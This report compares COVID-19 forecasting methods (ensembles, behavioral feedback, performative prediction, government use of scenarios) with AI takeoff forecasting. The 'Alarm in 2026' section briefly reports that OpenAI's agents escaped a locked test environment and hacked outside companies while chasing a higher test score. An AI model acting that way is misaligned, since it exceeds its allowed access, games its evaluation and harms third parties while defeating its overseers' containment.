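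The method was settled before it was tested on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained ensembles beat the equally weighted ones for American deaths, but did worse for American cases and for both cases and deaths in Europe.

The Delta wave shows why past scores were a poor guide to weighting models of cases. In July 2021, the Karlen-pypm model was the only one in the hub that predicted rapid growth, and it had by far the best scores. The trained ensemble gave it more weight in response. But Karlen-pypm kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst scores in the hub. Much the same happened with the JHUAPL-Bucky model during the Omicron wave. Models of deaths performed more consistently, so their past scores were a better guide.

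The hub reduced the problem in January 2022 by capping any one model's weight at 30%. In Europe, about half the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models left some countries with hardly any.

The hub made a simpler change in July 2020 that helped more reliably. It switched from the mean of the models' quantiles to the median, because one extreme forecast can pull a mean far from the other forecasts. Such forecasts came from software errors, bad assumptions and faulty data, like a spike in Ohio's reported deaths in February 2021. But a lone model also has little effect on the median when it is right, as Karlen-pypm was in July 2021.

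*Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, a master's thesis (Grimbeck, 2026), reached similar conclusions using 15 models and 324 simulated epidemics. The unweighted median beat both the individual models and the weighted ensembles. Weighting helped slightly, and only where the same models stayed good from one epidemic to the next.

Sherratt and colleagues tried weighting individual simulations by how well they matched the data so far. With up to nine weeks of data, this made the projections for Spain worse. With all 31 weeks, weighting improved the typical score across countries and outcomes by 23%, but by then more than half of the projection period was over. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project similarly kept only the simulations that fit METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, but it had only one data point.

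### Why similar models add little

Suppose n equally good models have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding models shrinks (1 − ρ)/n toward zero but leaves ρ unchanged. The table gives the share of a single model's variance that remains.

| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 5 models | 28 models | Unlimited models |
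|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 61% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Averaging two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 works better than averaging any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by a smaller percentage. With five models, it is only 8% below that of a single model at a correlation of 0.8, compared with 40% at 0.2. These figures assume that the models are right on average. If they are all biased in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the bias.

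Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, found an average correlation of about 0.60 among a selection of the US hub's case models. The models fell into three groups, within which the correlation averaged 0.82. At a correlation of 0.60, combining even an unlimited number of equally good models helps no more than combining 1.7 independent ones. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the high correlation to a narrow choice of methods and data, since most teams used the same case, hospital and death counts and few added anything else.

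The hub's combined forecast of deaths had 66% of the baseline's error, while the median model had 87%. The combined forecast had only 1% less error than the best single model, but that comparison understates the benefit of combining models, because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best.

Their illustration of what independent models could achieve errs in the other direction, overstating the gain. It divides the typical error by the number of models instead of by the square root of that number. Twenty-eight independent and unbiased models would cut the error to about a fifth, not a twenty-eighth, which would still be a much larger gain than the hub got.

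Dudley and Eisenberg want hubs to reward models for what they add to the ensemble. A mediocre model that uses new information can improve a combined forecast more than an accurate model that resembles the others, as long as it beats a simple baseline.

### Could takeoff models form an ensemble?

The existing takeoff models are probably closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top, although nobody can measure the correlation of their errors without outcomes. Some were built on others. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, Davidson's model uses the training requirements from Cotra's 2020 report, which had a median date of 2052. If Cotra overestimated the computation needed, both models' dates are too late for the same reason.

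The newer models use the same data, from METR. titotal observed that most of the six curves drawn through those data predict superhuman coders within ten years because they share three assumptions: current trends will continue, superhuman coding is possible in the near future, and time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress. If time horizons don't measure something that a good AI researcher needs, all of those curves are wrong for the same reason.

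In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved toward earlier dates, and that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. But survey respondents and market traders can read the models, and they all watch the same AI systems improve, so the agreement is some evidence, but less than three independent methods would provide. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues also say that the field draws on a narrow set of methods, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology.

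A useful ensemble would also need every model to forecast the same event. Takeoff models have different endpoints, so averaging their dates would be meaningless. Organizers using the hub format could fix this by asking each team for the year-by-year probability of one precisely defined event.

If modelers did that, a linear opinion pool would suit their main disagreements, which are about how AI progress works. Either AI R&D feedback is strong enough to make progress accelerate or it isn't, and a forecast halfway between may be wrong in both cases. Smaller disagreements, such as whether the time horizon doubles every 4 or 4.5 months, look more like measurement noise and are safe to average.

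This suggests grouping similar models before combining them, which Howerton and colleagues and Dudley and Eisenberg both consider. Suppose four models extrapolate METR's data and each gives an 80% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030, while a fifth, based on economic data, gives 10%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 66%. If the four similar models count as one, it is 45%. Someone has to decide which models are similar, and with so few models that decision can affect the combined forecast more than anything inside the models.

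Trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging, would be risky for models of AI takeoff. Suppose five models give chances of 90%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5% for a takeoff before some date. Their average is 24%, but trimming reduces it to 8%. That makes sense if the 90% comes from a coding error, but a government worried about a fast takeoff would not want to discard the only model that predicts one.

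Past scores can't determine how to weight takeoff models in an ensemble, because no takeoff has happened yet and there may only ever be one. Modelers could score intermediate results instead, such as next year's time horizons, but this would favor whichever model fits the current phase. If progress is accelerating, models with strong acceleration will have the best recent scores, and a trained ensemble would rely on them most heavily just before any slowdown. It is more honest to use equal weights, or to choose weights by judgment and defend them openly as such.

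### Combining people's forecasts

Surveys and forecasting platforms already combine AI forecasts, although they combine people's judgments more often than models. People's errors can have a common source too. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, everyone saw the same out-of-date starting figure for AI companies' revenue. This partly explains why the revenue forecast was low, and adding respondents would not have corrected the resulting error.

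For longer-range questions, the combined answer depends heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Different wordings of the same question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

These medians are also unstable. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. On Metaculus, a platform that combines predictions from many users, estimates for some definitions of human-level AI went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. New evidence can justify a large revision, but the earlier estimates also came from a crowd, and its size didn't protect it from being badly wrong.

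### One good model or many rough ones?

In the discussion under titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model, a commenter asked which better model people should use instead. Gregory Lewis interpreted titotal's argument to mean that anyone basing important decisions on such models should use a wide range of them, including some in which progress slows or stalls, and give very little weight to the *AI 2027* model. titotal advised choosing plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty, but had not proposed an ensemble.

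Lifland answered that such plans are hard to choose without at least a vague idea of how likely the outcomes are. This is another reason to publish the "least bad" model, which gives a number where people would otherwise rely on intuition. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that most AI forecasts would do worse under the same scrutiny, because a critic would soon find that someone had made the numbers up.

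Another commenter objected that the best available model may still not be worth using. The commenter considered the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one worse than having no formal model, even if nobody had a better one.

Lewis and Lifland disagree less than it seems. An ensemble needs people to publish models, and Lifland's is one of the few detailed enough to include. Publishing it is compatible with giving it a low weight. Deciding what else to include is harder, since a model in which AI progress stops at an arbitrary point doesn't deserve equal weight just because it adds variety.

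titotal's six curves allow a rough test of a wide ensemble. The median of their 80% time horizons for April 2026 is about 2.9 hours, close to the 3 hours that the best AI models passed that month, although most of the individual curves were far off.

By September the same median was about 6 hours, far below Naam's estimate of 26.7. Without the last gasp curve, which levels off at 10 hours, the median would have been about 8.

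## What happens when people respond to the danger or to the forecast?

When COVID-19 spread, people avoided each other, which slowed the virus. Many would have done so without a forecast, because they could see the epidemic. People can also respond to a forecast, for example when a government closes schools because a model projects full hospitals. Modelers can include people's response to the epidemic in their equations. The response to a forecast is harder to handle, because publishing the forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

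With AI, impressive results and optimistic forecasts attract money, which speeds up progress, while alarm may lead companies or governments to slow it down. Both happened in 2026, and so far the money has had the larger effect.

### An epidemic that slows itself

Suppose an infected person would infect 2.5 others if nobody took precautions, and people become more careful as the number of infectious people, I, rises. Few people are immune yet. The reproduction number is then

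R = 2.5/(1 + kI)

where k measures how strongly people react. Growth stops when R reaches 1, which happens when 1 + kI = 2.5, or I = 1.5/k.

In a city of a million people with k = 1/2,000, growth stops at 3,000 infectious people, or 0.3% of the population. If nobody reacted, infections would keep rising until 60% of the city had caught the disease, the point at which immunity would bring R down to 1.

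Infections then stay near 3,000, because if they fall below that, people relax and R rises above 1 again. If people stay infectious for 10 days, about 300 catch the disease each day, so only 3% of the city becomes immune in 100 days. The plateau sinks slowly as immunity builds up. Once a fifth of the city is immune, it has fallen to 1/k, or 2,000 people.

People react late because they respond to deaths and crowded hospitals, which lag infections by weeks. If infections double every week and people respond to conditions from three weeks before, infections could reach up to eight times the plateau level. People then cut their contacts sharply, deaths fall, people relax, and a new wave begins. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, a team led by Hazhir Rahmandad describes this cycle as the main way a model can reproduce the pandemic's waves without outside causes such as weather or holidays.

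The team also uses it to explain why the flat-line baseline was so hard to beat. If behavior keeps pulling R back toward 1, cases and deaths tend to stay near their current level, which is what the baseline predicted without modeling behavior.

### Does adding behavior improve the models?

Lopez and colleagues found that three of the case models they evaluated allowed for changes in behavior. One of these, CU-select, was among the six models that beat the baseline for both the states and the country, but three models are too few to show whether the assumption helped. Seven of the 26 models in the evaluation used data on people's movements, which show what people are doing now but not what they will do next.

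*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on deaths in 19 states and Washington, D.C., between March and July 2020. It compared a standard model with three versions in which transmission falls as deaths rise, one of which uses the same formula as the example above. Each of the three fit the data better than the standard model in at least 18 of the 20 places.

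The standard model underestimated the basic reproduction number relative to the behavioral models in all 20 places, with a median difference of 1.26 from one of those models. It also overestimated the share of people who would eventually be infected, by a median of 3 percentage points. These errors, which seem to contradict each other, both come from fitting the fast early growth and the later slowdown with a single transmission rate. The fitted rate is too low for the early growth, and because only immunity can slow the spread in this model, matching the slowdown requires more infections.

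This tested fit to past data, not forecasts. The team left out places where deaths were still rising or had leveled off at a high rate, so the results apply to places with one clear wave.

Rahmandad's team ran the most direct test of forecasts by building a simple model and then removing one feature at a time. In the full model, transmission depends on the recent death rate, and people may react faster to rising deaths than to falling ones. The team forecast deaths for 53 states and territories from 46 dates, up to 20 weeks ahead. Beyond five weeks, the full model ranked second among those it could be compared with. Without the reaction to deaths, it did worse than most of the models in the US hub.

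That is a large effect from one change, but the team built the model afterwards and acknowledges that hindsight probably helped. The test also ended before Delta. Among the hub's own models, the team found only one that generated the reaction within the model. In that model, governments imposed restrictions when daily deaths passed 8 per million people and lifted them when deaths fell again.

*Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three ways of including behavior in epidemic models, using the first wave of deaths in nine cities and regions around the world. The table shows the error of forecasts up to four weeks ahead, relative to a baseline that assumed no change.

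| How the model represents behavior | Median relative WIS | Forecasts better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People become cautious as deaths rise, and later relax | 0.64 | Nearly 70% |
| Google data on people's movements | 0.67 | 60% |
| Transmission falls as recent and total deaths rise | 0.83 | 58% |

All three models did better than the baseline, but the study didn't include a matching model without behavior, so it can't show how much of the gain came from modeling behavior. The models fit the deaths about equally well but produced different estimates of the basic reproduction number. For Santiago, the model with movement data estimated 4.2, and the other two less than 2. A forecaster could therefore predict next month's deaths well while being wrong about why they were changing.

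Movement data helped most when behavior changed abruptly. For ten days in April 2020, a model in *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* projected 30,716 cases in Los Angeles without such data and 12,650 with them. The actual number was 10,496. This is a single example, and the data were less useful elsewhere. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2023), in *The limits of human mobility traces to predict the spread of COVID-19*, studied more than 200 European regions over a year and found that knowing people's past movements did not consistently help.

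In New York City, up-to-date movement data sometimes made forecasts worse. Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City*, used phone data on visits to restaurants, shops and other places. In the summer of 2020, their model was less accurate than a version that kept visits at their early June level, because people went out more after the city reopened and the model predicted a rise in cases that didn't come. In the winter of 2020, it was more accurate than that version.

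Even the better version held people's behavior fixed during the forecast period. That is a reasonable shortcut for a week or two, but a forecast over several months needs some rule for how people will react.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The epidemic modeler Alessandro Vespignani told Northeastern University (2025) that epidemics differ from the weather because people's precautions change how a disease spreads, while opening umbrellas doesn't stop the rain. Since people may take precautions because of a forecast, an epidemic forecast can prevent the events it predicts.

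Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. But in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome has a limited range and depends smoothly on the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after people have reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point.

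Suppose 1,000 people would die if nobody published a forecast, and each death in a published forecast f prompts enough caution to prevent half a death:

deaths = 1,000 − 0.5f

If the number of deaths equals 1,000 minus half the number forecast, a forecast of 1,000 leads to 500 deaths. The only forecast that comes true is about 667, because 1,000 − 0.5 × 667 is about 667. Forecasting is self-defeating in this example because predicting more deaths causes fewer.

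A self-fulfilling forecast works the other way. Suppose an industry would grow by 20% a year without a forecast, and optimism attracts investment:

growth = 20% + 0.5f

If the published forecast is 20%, the industry grows by 30%, and only a forecast of 40% comes true. Someone who measured the industry's growth before publishing a forecast would have no reason to predict 40%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this problem into machine learning. In its main example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data produced after people act on its predictions. It also studies what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on the latest data.

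The simple examples show the same process if the situation repeats and each new forecast equals the last outcome. The third column of the table shows a stronger reaction, in which each predicted death prevents one and a half deaths.

| | Deaths = 1,000 − 0.5f | Deaths = 1,000 − 1.5f | Growth = 20% + 0.5f |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 1,000 | 500 | 20% |
| First outcome | 500 | 250 | 30% |
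| Second outcome | 750 | 625 | 35% |
| Third outcome | 625 | 63 | 37.5% |
| Fourth outcome | 688 | 906 | 38.8% |
| Forecast that comes true | 667 | 400 | 40% |

With the weaker reactions, each correction brings the forecast closer to the right number. With the strong one, each correction overshoots by more than the last, even though a forecast of 400 would come true. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for machine learning, where retraining reliably converges only if people react weakly enough and the model's loss function meets certain conditions.

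A forecast that comes true isn't necessarily the best one to publish. In the example, an accurate forecast of 667 leads to 167 more deaths than an exaggerated forecast of 1,000. A forecaster judged only on accuracy would publish 667. But a public health agency that knowingly published 1,000 would be misleading the public to protect it, and people might stop listening once they found out.

The agency can avoid this choice by publishing a scenario projection that 1,000 people will die if nobody changes their behavior. That statement can be true whatever people then do.

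### When a missed forecast was a good warning

If a team forecasts 1,000 deaths and 500 people die, the team may have been right about the danger and wrong about the number of deaths only because people acted on the forecast. Judging the forecast by its error alone would then penalize the team for being useful. Modelers have often defended the early projections of millions of COVID-19 deaths this way.

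But a forecaster who was wrong can use the same defense. In the example, 1,000 people would have died without the warning, and the reaction halved the number. If only 600 would have died, and each predicted death prevented a tenth of a death, the forecast of 1,000 would have prevented 100 deaths and also left 500. So we can't tell from the death count alone whether the warning was good or the forecast was far too high.

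Data on behavior can help, but they rarely show why people acted. Zhang and colleagues report from phone data that visits to public places in New York City had fallen by 81% by April 12, 2020. Government orders, crowded hospitals, news from Italy and published projections all discouraged visits, and the phone data can't show how much each contributed. It would be more informative to compare places that received a forecast at different times, or to check whether people changed their behavior before or after it came out.

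If people had prevented infections because of the US hub's case forecasts, those forecasts would have been too high. Most were too low while cases were rising, when a warning would have mattered most, so people's responses to the forecasts can't explain those misses. Such responses might explain some of the overprediction around peaks, but a simpler explanation is that many models extended the recent trend.

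Forecasters who want credit for a warning should therefore state in advance what they expect to happen if people don't react, and how large a reaction would change that outcome. Anyone can then check whether a reaction that large took place.

### Why AI attracts money before caution

In an epidemic, someone who takes a precaution such as staying home is less likely to get sick, whatever other people do. Millions of people therefore slowed the virus without coordinating.

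An AI company that slows down takes most of the loss itself but shares any gain in safety with everyone else, and its rivals may overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position this way. A company that is optimistic about AI can therefore act on its own by buying more chips, while acting on caution mostly requires an agreement or a law.

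Davidson's takeoff model includes the optimistic reaction as a "wakeup", when investors and governments grasp how valuable AI could be and spending on it starts to grow much faster. Davidson guessed that the wakeup would happen around 2034, but it seems to have come years earlier. By July 2026, Axios was calling the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history and estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

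Some of this spending is a response to AI itself, as when a company buys chips because customers are already paying for its product. Some is a response to forecasts, since investors pay today for revenue they expect years from now. Both kinds of spending, together with AI R&D feedback, speed up progress.

A self-fulfilling loop can also lower growth. In the growth example, if the forecast drops from 40% to 20%, growth falls to 30% even though the technology hasn't changed. A disappointing year could likewise reduce investment in AI and make the next year disappointing too. Models that treat spending as a fixed input can't show this effect.

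Now suppose alarm also reacts to the forecast and slows growth:

growth = 20% + 0.5f − cf

If c is 0.3, the forecast that comes true is 25%. If c is 0.7, it is about 17%, which is below the growth expected without any forecast. Nobody has measured either reaction well enough to rule out either case. A takeoff modeler has to estimate the difference between two uncertain numbers without knowing in advance whether it is positive or negative.

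Forecasts are also harder to judge when the forecaster runs an AI company. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well: learning what will happen and steering events toward the prediction. A chief executive who forecasts a new AI system for next year can also assign the staff and chips to build it. If the forecast comes true, it may reflect the executive's control more than insight, and it is weaker evidence that the executive can forecast things the company doesn't control.

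### Alarm in 2026

Alarm grew quickly in 2026. On July 28, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (text reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder points out that they want the ability to slow down if necessary, not a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and OpenAI endorsed it as a company.

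The statement responds partly to a forecast. It warns that automated AI research may accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. But Axios traces the wider push for a slowdown to a series of events:

- In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
- In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause.
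- On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a test.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last incident forced the company to pause its model training. The pause resembles a person staying home after seeing a neighbor fall ill, and it required no agreement with competitors. But it was one company's reaction to its own accident, and there's no sign that it slowed the industry.

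Politicians reacted too. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that a moratorium on data centers was becoming a mainstream demand among House Democrats. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate their pace, arguing that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

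The federal government has gone furthest in practice. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

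Delaying a model's release affects takeoff less than one might expect, because the company can still use the model in its own research, which keeps AI R&D feedback going. Delays could still cut revenue and, with it, the money for the next model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggests slowing the feedback itself by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also supports outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

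A fixed wait matters more as progress gets faster. In the earlier example, research speed first doubles in six months and each further doubling takes 0.7 times as long, so the total time stays under 20 months however many doublings occur. Adding a three-month wait between doublings raises the time for five of them from about 17 months to about 29. The total then grows without limit, because every additional doubling takes at least three months.

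This calculation treats each doubling as a new model and assumes that all progress stops during the wait. People and older models would keep working, so the delay would be shorter. But the calculation shows that a modest rule, if companies followed it, could change the shape of a takeoff forecast as well as its date.

The proposal is not yet law, and it faces strong economic resistance. Axios reports that a record third of American wealth depends on stocks tied to AI, so a slowdown would hurt many people outside the industry. American companies and officials also fear losing their lead to China. Meanwhile, METR's study of Anthropic found that progress had sped up over the past year. Alarm may still slow AI down, but by late 2026 it had led to more statements than restrictions.

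### Tracking the number and missing the reaction

In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024), Lukas Gloor, a writer on AI risk, describes a common mistake in forecasts about COVID-19 and AI. The forecaster predicts a narrow measure well but ignores how the thing being measured will change the world around it. The result is a forecast of a world that doesn't make sense, such as one where hospitals are overflowing but restaurants are as full as ever.

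Gloor made this mistake in 2020 by expecting a larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns than there was. People in countries without lockdowns also stayed home once they read about crowded hospitals and knew someone who was ill. Lockdowns therefore saved fewer lives than Gloor had expected, but they also did less economic damage, because the economy would have suffered anyway.

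Gloor's main example for AI is ChatGPT. Many people who worried about AI had followed its growing capabilities but had not expected a single product to make the public and politicians take the risks seriously. They had also spent years discussing whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer, and had given less thought to whether companies would connect their AI systems to the internet for profit.

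Gloor admits that this may be hindsight. One commenter replied that at least part of it was foreseeable, because publications from 2015 and 2018 had predicted that companies would have financial reasons to release ever more capable AI. Another commenter thought that both the COVID-19 and ChatGPT examples came from underestimating how strongly people react to danger, and called this "sleepwalk bias".

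The forecasts for 2025 went wrong in the opposite direction, since both AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* predicted a stronger public reaction than surveys found. A forecaster who corrected for sleepwalk bias by predicting an even stronger reaction would have done worse.

The reaction in 2026 came largely from people inside the industry, who had seen the systems and incidents firsthand. People's response to COVID-19 also depended partly on whether they knew someone who was ill. Most people have not experienced AI as a danger, so a model that ties public alarm to benchmark scores would probably predict alarm too early.

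Gloor suggests writing detailed scenarios, because it's easier to notice a missing reaction in a story than in a doubling time. This is a good way to find things a model has left out. But the writer still has to estimate how strong the reaction will be, and a vivid story can make one guess about people's behavior seem more certain than it is.

### Has *AI 2027* changed what it predicted?

*AI 2027* is both a forecast and a warning. If it persuades companies and governments to slow down, its dates will be wrong, but its authors would welcome the slowdown.

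Reactions to the warning can't explain why progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. The leading companies kept adding computing power about as fast as the scenario assumed, which is hard to reconcile with holding back. The interruption in June and July 2026 lasted 19 days and affected one company's models, so it could account for a delay of a few weeks at most.

The scenario's effect on opinion is harder to judge. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared 15 months after *AI 2027* and is about the same danger, AI that automates AI research. Some signatories had probably read *AI 2027*, but they could have reached the same view without reading any scenario. They worked at companies where AI was already writing much of the code, and the statement came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies.

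The scenario may also have encouraged the race it warns about. A reader who believes that the first company to automate AI research will gain a decisive lead has reason to call for a slowdown, but also to try to get there first. According to Axios, Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

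Researchers could learn more by asking signatories, officials and investors what changed their minds, and when. Without such evidence, a slow takeoff would prove neither that the warning in *AI 2027* worked nor that the danger was never there.

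## How did governments use COVID-19 models, and what follows for AI scenarios?

COVID-19 models helped governments most when they compared several courses of action under stated assumptions, and when the results arrived before the decision. They did harm when officials or newspapers took a single number as a prediction. Many readers made a similar mistake with *AI 2027*, treating its title as a date its authors were confident about.

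### Report 9 and the option of doing nothing

The Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), known as Report 9, on March 16, 2020. The team assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9% of infected people would die. It predicted that 81% of the population would catch the virus if nobody did anything. Its prediction of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in an unmitigated epidemic" made headlines (quoted in Links Medicus' summary, 2020).

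Most of the report compared ways to avoid that outcome. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding people over 70 would roughly halve deaths, but hospitals would still need about eight times as many intensive care beds as they could provide. Only measures that cut contacts across the whole population would keep demand for beds within capacity. *The coronavirus response*, a critical article about the British models, calls the differences between the options dramatic and examines the assumptions behind them.

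The British government told people to avoid unnecessary contact on March 16, the day the report appeared, and imposed a lockdown a week later. The report's web page says the modeling had already informed policy in Britain and elsewhere "in recent weeks", so ministers knew of the danger before then. A witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in a 2023 written statement that Imperial was never the only source of advice to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group.

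Because people did act, the eventual death toll can't show whether the no-action figure was right. The figure was useful for comparing inaction with action, but governments had been slow to make that comparison. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four governments in the UK knew that up to 80% of the population would be infected in the "reasonable worst case", yet February 2020 was "a lost month". Officials had treated 80% as the worst case, but it was almost the same as the 81% that Imperial's model projected if they carried on as they were.

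The advisers made mistakes too. The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said scientists had been "wrong" to think they could fine-tune restrictions to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

People can also misread scenarios about the past. The inquiry stated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, a figure from modeling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two professors, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that this presents speculative modeling as settled fact. They have a point about the wording, because the earlier lockdown never happened and its effect can only be estimated. But judging the timing of the lockdown requires some estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

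### IHME's symmetrical curve

American officials found it easier to use forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which gave a peak date and the number of hospital beds needed for each state. On March 26, 2020, IHME predicted about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000. White House officials cited IHME's numbers at briefings.

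The early model had no susceptible or infectious people in it. It fitted a curve to the cumulative deaths D at time t:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final death toll, β is the date of the peak and α sets how sharply deaths rise. The function erf makes cumulative deaths follow an S-shaped curve, so daily deaths form a bell curve that falls exactly as fast as it rises, and half of all deaths come before the peak. The modelers took the general shape from places such as Wuhan, where a very strict lockdown had brought deaths down quickly.

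American restrictions were looser, and deaths fell slowly. The speed of the decline greatly affects the total. After a peak of 2,000 daily deaths, about 20,000 more people die if daily deaths halve every week, and about 87,000 if they halve every month.

In April IHME lowered its forecast to about 60,000 deaths by August 4, and President Trump repeated the figure. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April. By then IHME had raised its forecast to about 72,000, and on May 4 it switched to a new model that forecast about 134,000. The actual count on August 4 was about 156,000. State governors were deciding when to reopen while the forecast was lowest.

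The intervals were also too narrow. The statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, with several colleagues, checked the early one-day-ahead forecasts and found that on some days about 70% of states had death counts outside their 95% intervals.

IHME then changed its approach. Reiner, Barber and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, used a compartmental model to compare policies from September 2020 to the end of the following February:

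| Scenario | Total US deaths by February 28, 2021 |
|---|---|
| States keep lifting restrictions | 1,053,000 |
| States restore restrictions for six weeks once daily deaths pass 8 per million | 511,000 |
| The same, and 95% of people wear masks in public | 382,000 |

The recorded total was about 513,000, very close to the middle scenario. But that scenario assumed that states would order shutdowns at 8 deaths per million, and some, such as South Dakota, went far above that without doing so. Some of the accuracy was therefore probably luck. A governor could still learn from the table that masks might save well over 100,000 lives nationally, which the old curve could not have shown because it did not include masks.

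### Britain's Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, modelers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios for the Omicron variant in England. The scenarios differed in how well the virus evaded immunity and how well boosters worked. Without further government restrictions, they projected about 25,000 to 75,000 deaths by the end of April. A week later the government's modeling committee, SPI-M-O, summarized scenarios in which daily deaths in England peaked at 600 to 6,000, with 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions a day.

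Newspapers reported the high figures as scientists' predictions. Ministers met on December 20 and decided against new restrictions in England. Admissions peaked at a little over 2,000 a day and deaths at under 300, both below SPI-M-O's ranges.

The main scenarios assumed that Omicron was about as severe as the earlier Delta variant, but it turned out to be milder, as reports from South Africa had already suggested. *Chapter 5*, the modeling chapter of an official British report on the pandemic (2023), defends the modelers' caution on the grounds that South Africa differed in age structure and in its history of infection and vaccination, so nobody could tell whether Omicron would also be milder in Britain.

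That is a good reason to include high severity, but not to leave out low severity. When Fraser Nelson, editor of *The Spectator*, asked on Twitter why the scenarios lacked a milder variant, the committee's co-chair, Graham Medley, answered that modelers generally model what policy teams ask for, and that officials are mostly interested in situations where they have to decide something. Scenarios chosen that way can help hospitals prepare, but they are a poor guide to what will probably happen, and a reader who doesn't know how they were chosen will think they cover the plausible range. The American Scenario Modeling Hub, working on the same variant that month, made severity one of the two factors it varied across its scenarios.

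Much the same had happened in autumn 2020. Four groups produced winter scenarios for planning, and according to *Chapter 5*, many news outlets picked out the most pessimistic of the four. The chapter tells future advisers that "Modelling is not forecasting", but concedes that decision-makers, the press and the public all found this hard to grasp. Repeating the distinction is therefore unlikely to be enough. If people will read the scenarios as a forecast anyway, modelers should at least include the outcome they consider most likely and label it as such.

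### When to start the boosters

The decision on bivalent boosters, which targeted both the original virus and Omicron, came closer to the way modelers hope people will use their work. In summer 2022, American officials had to choose when to begin the autumn campaign. The Scenario Modeling Hub compared a September start with a November one, each with and without a new variant.

On September 1, the CDC's vaccine advisers saw modeling in which starting the booster campaign early prevented about 137,000 hospital admissions and 9,700 deaths. They voted for the new boosters that day, and the campaign began within days. The modeling was only one part of the case for the boosters, and it provided no evidence of how well the new vaccine worked, because the modelers had to assume that.

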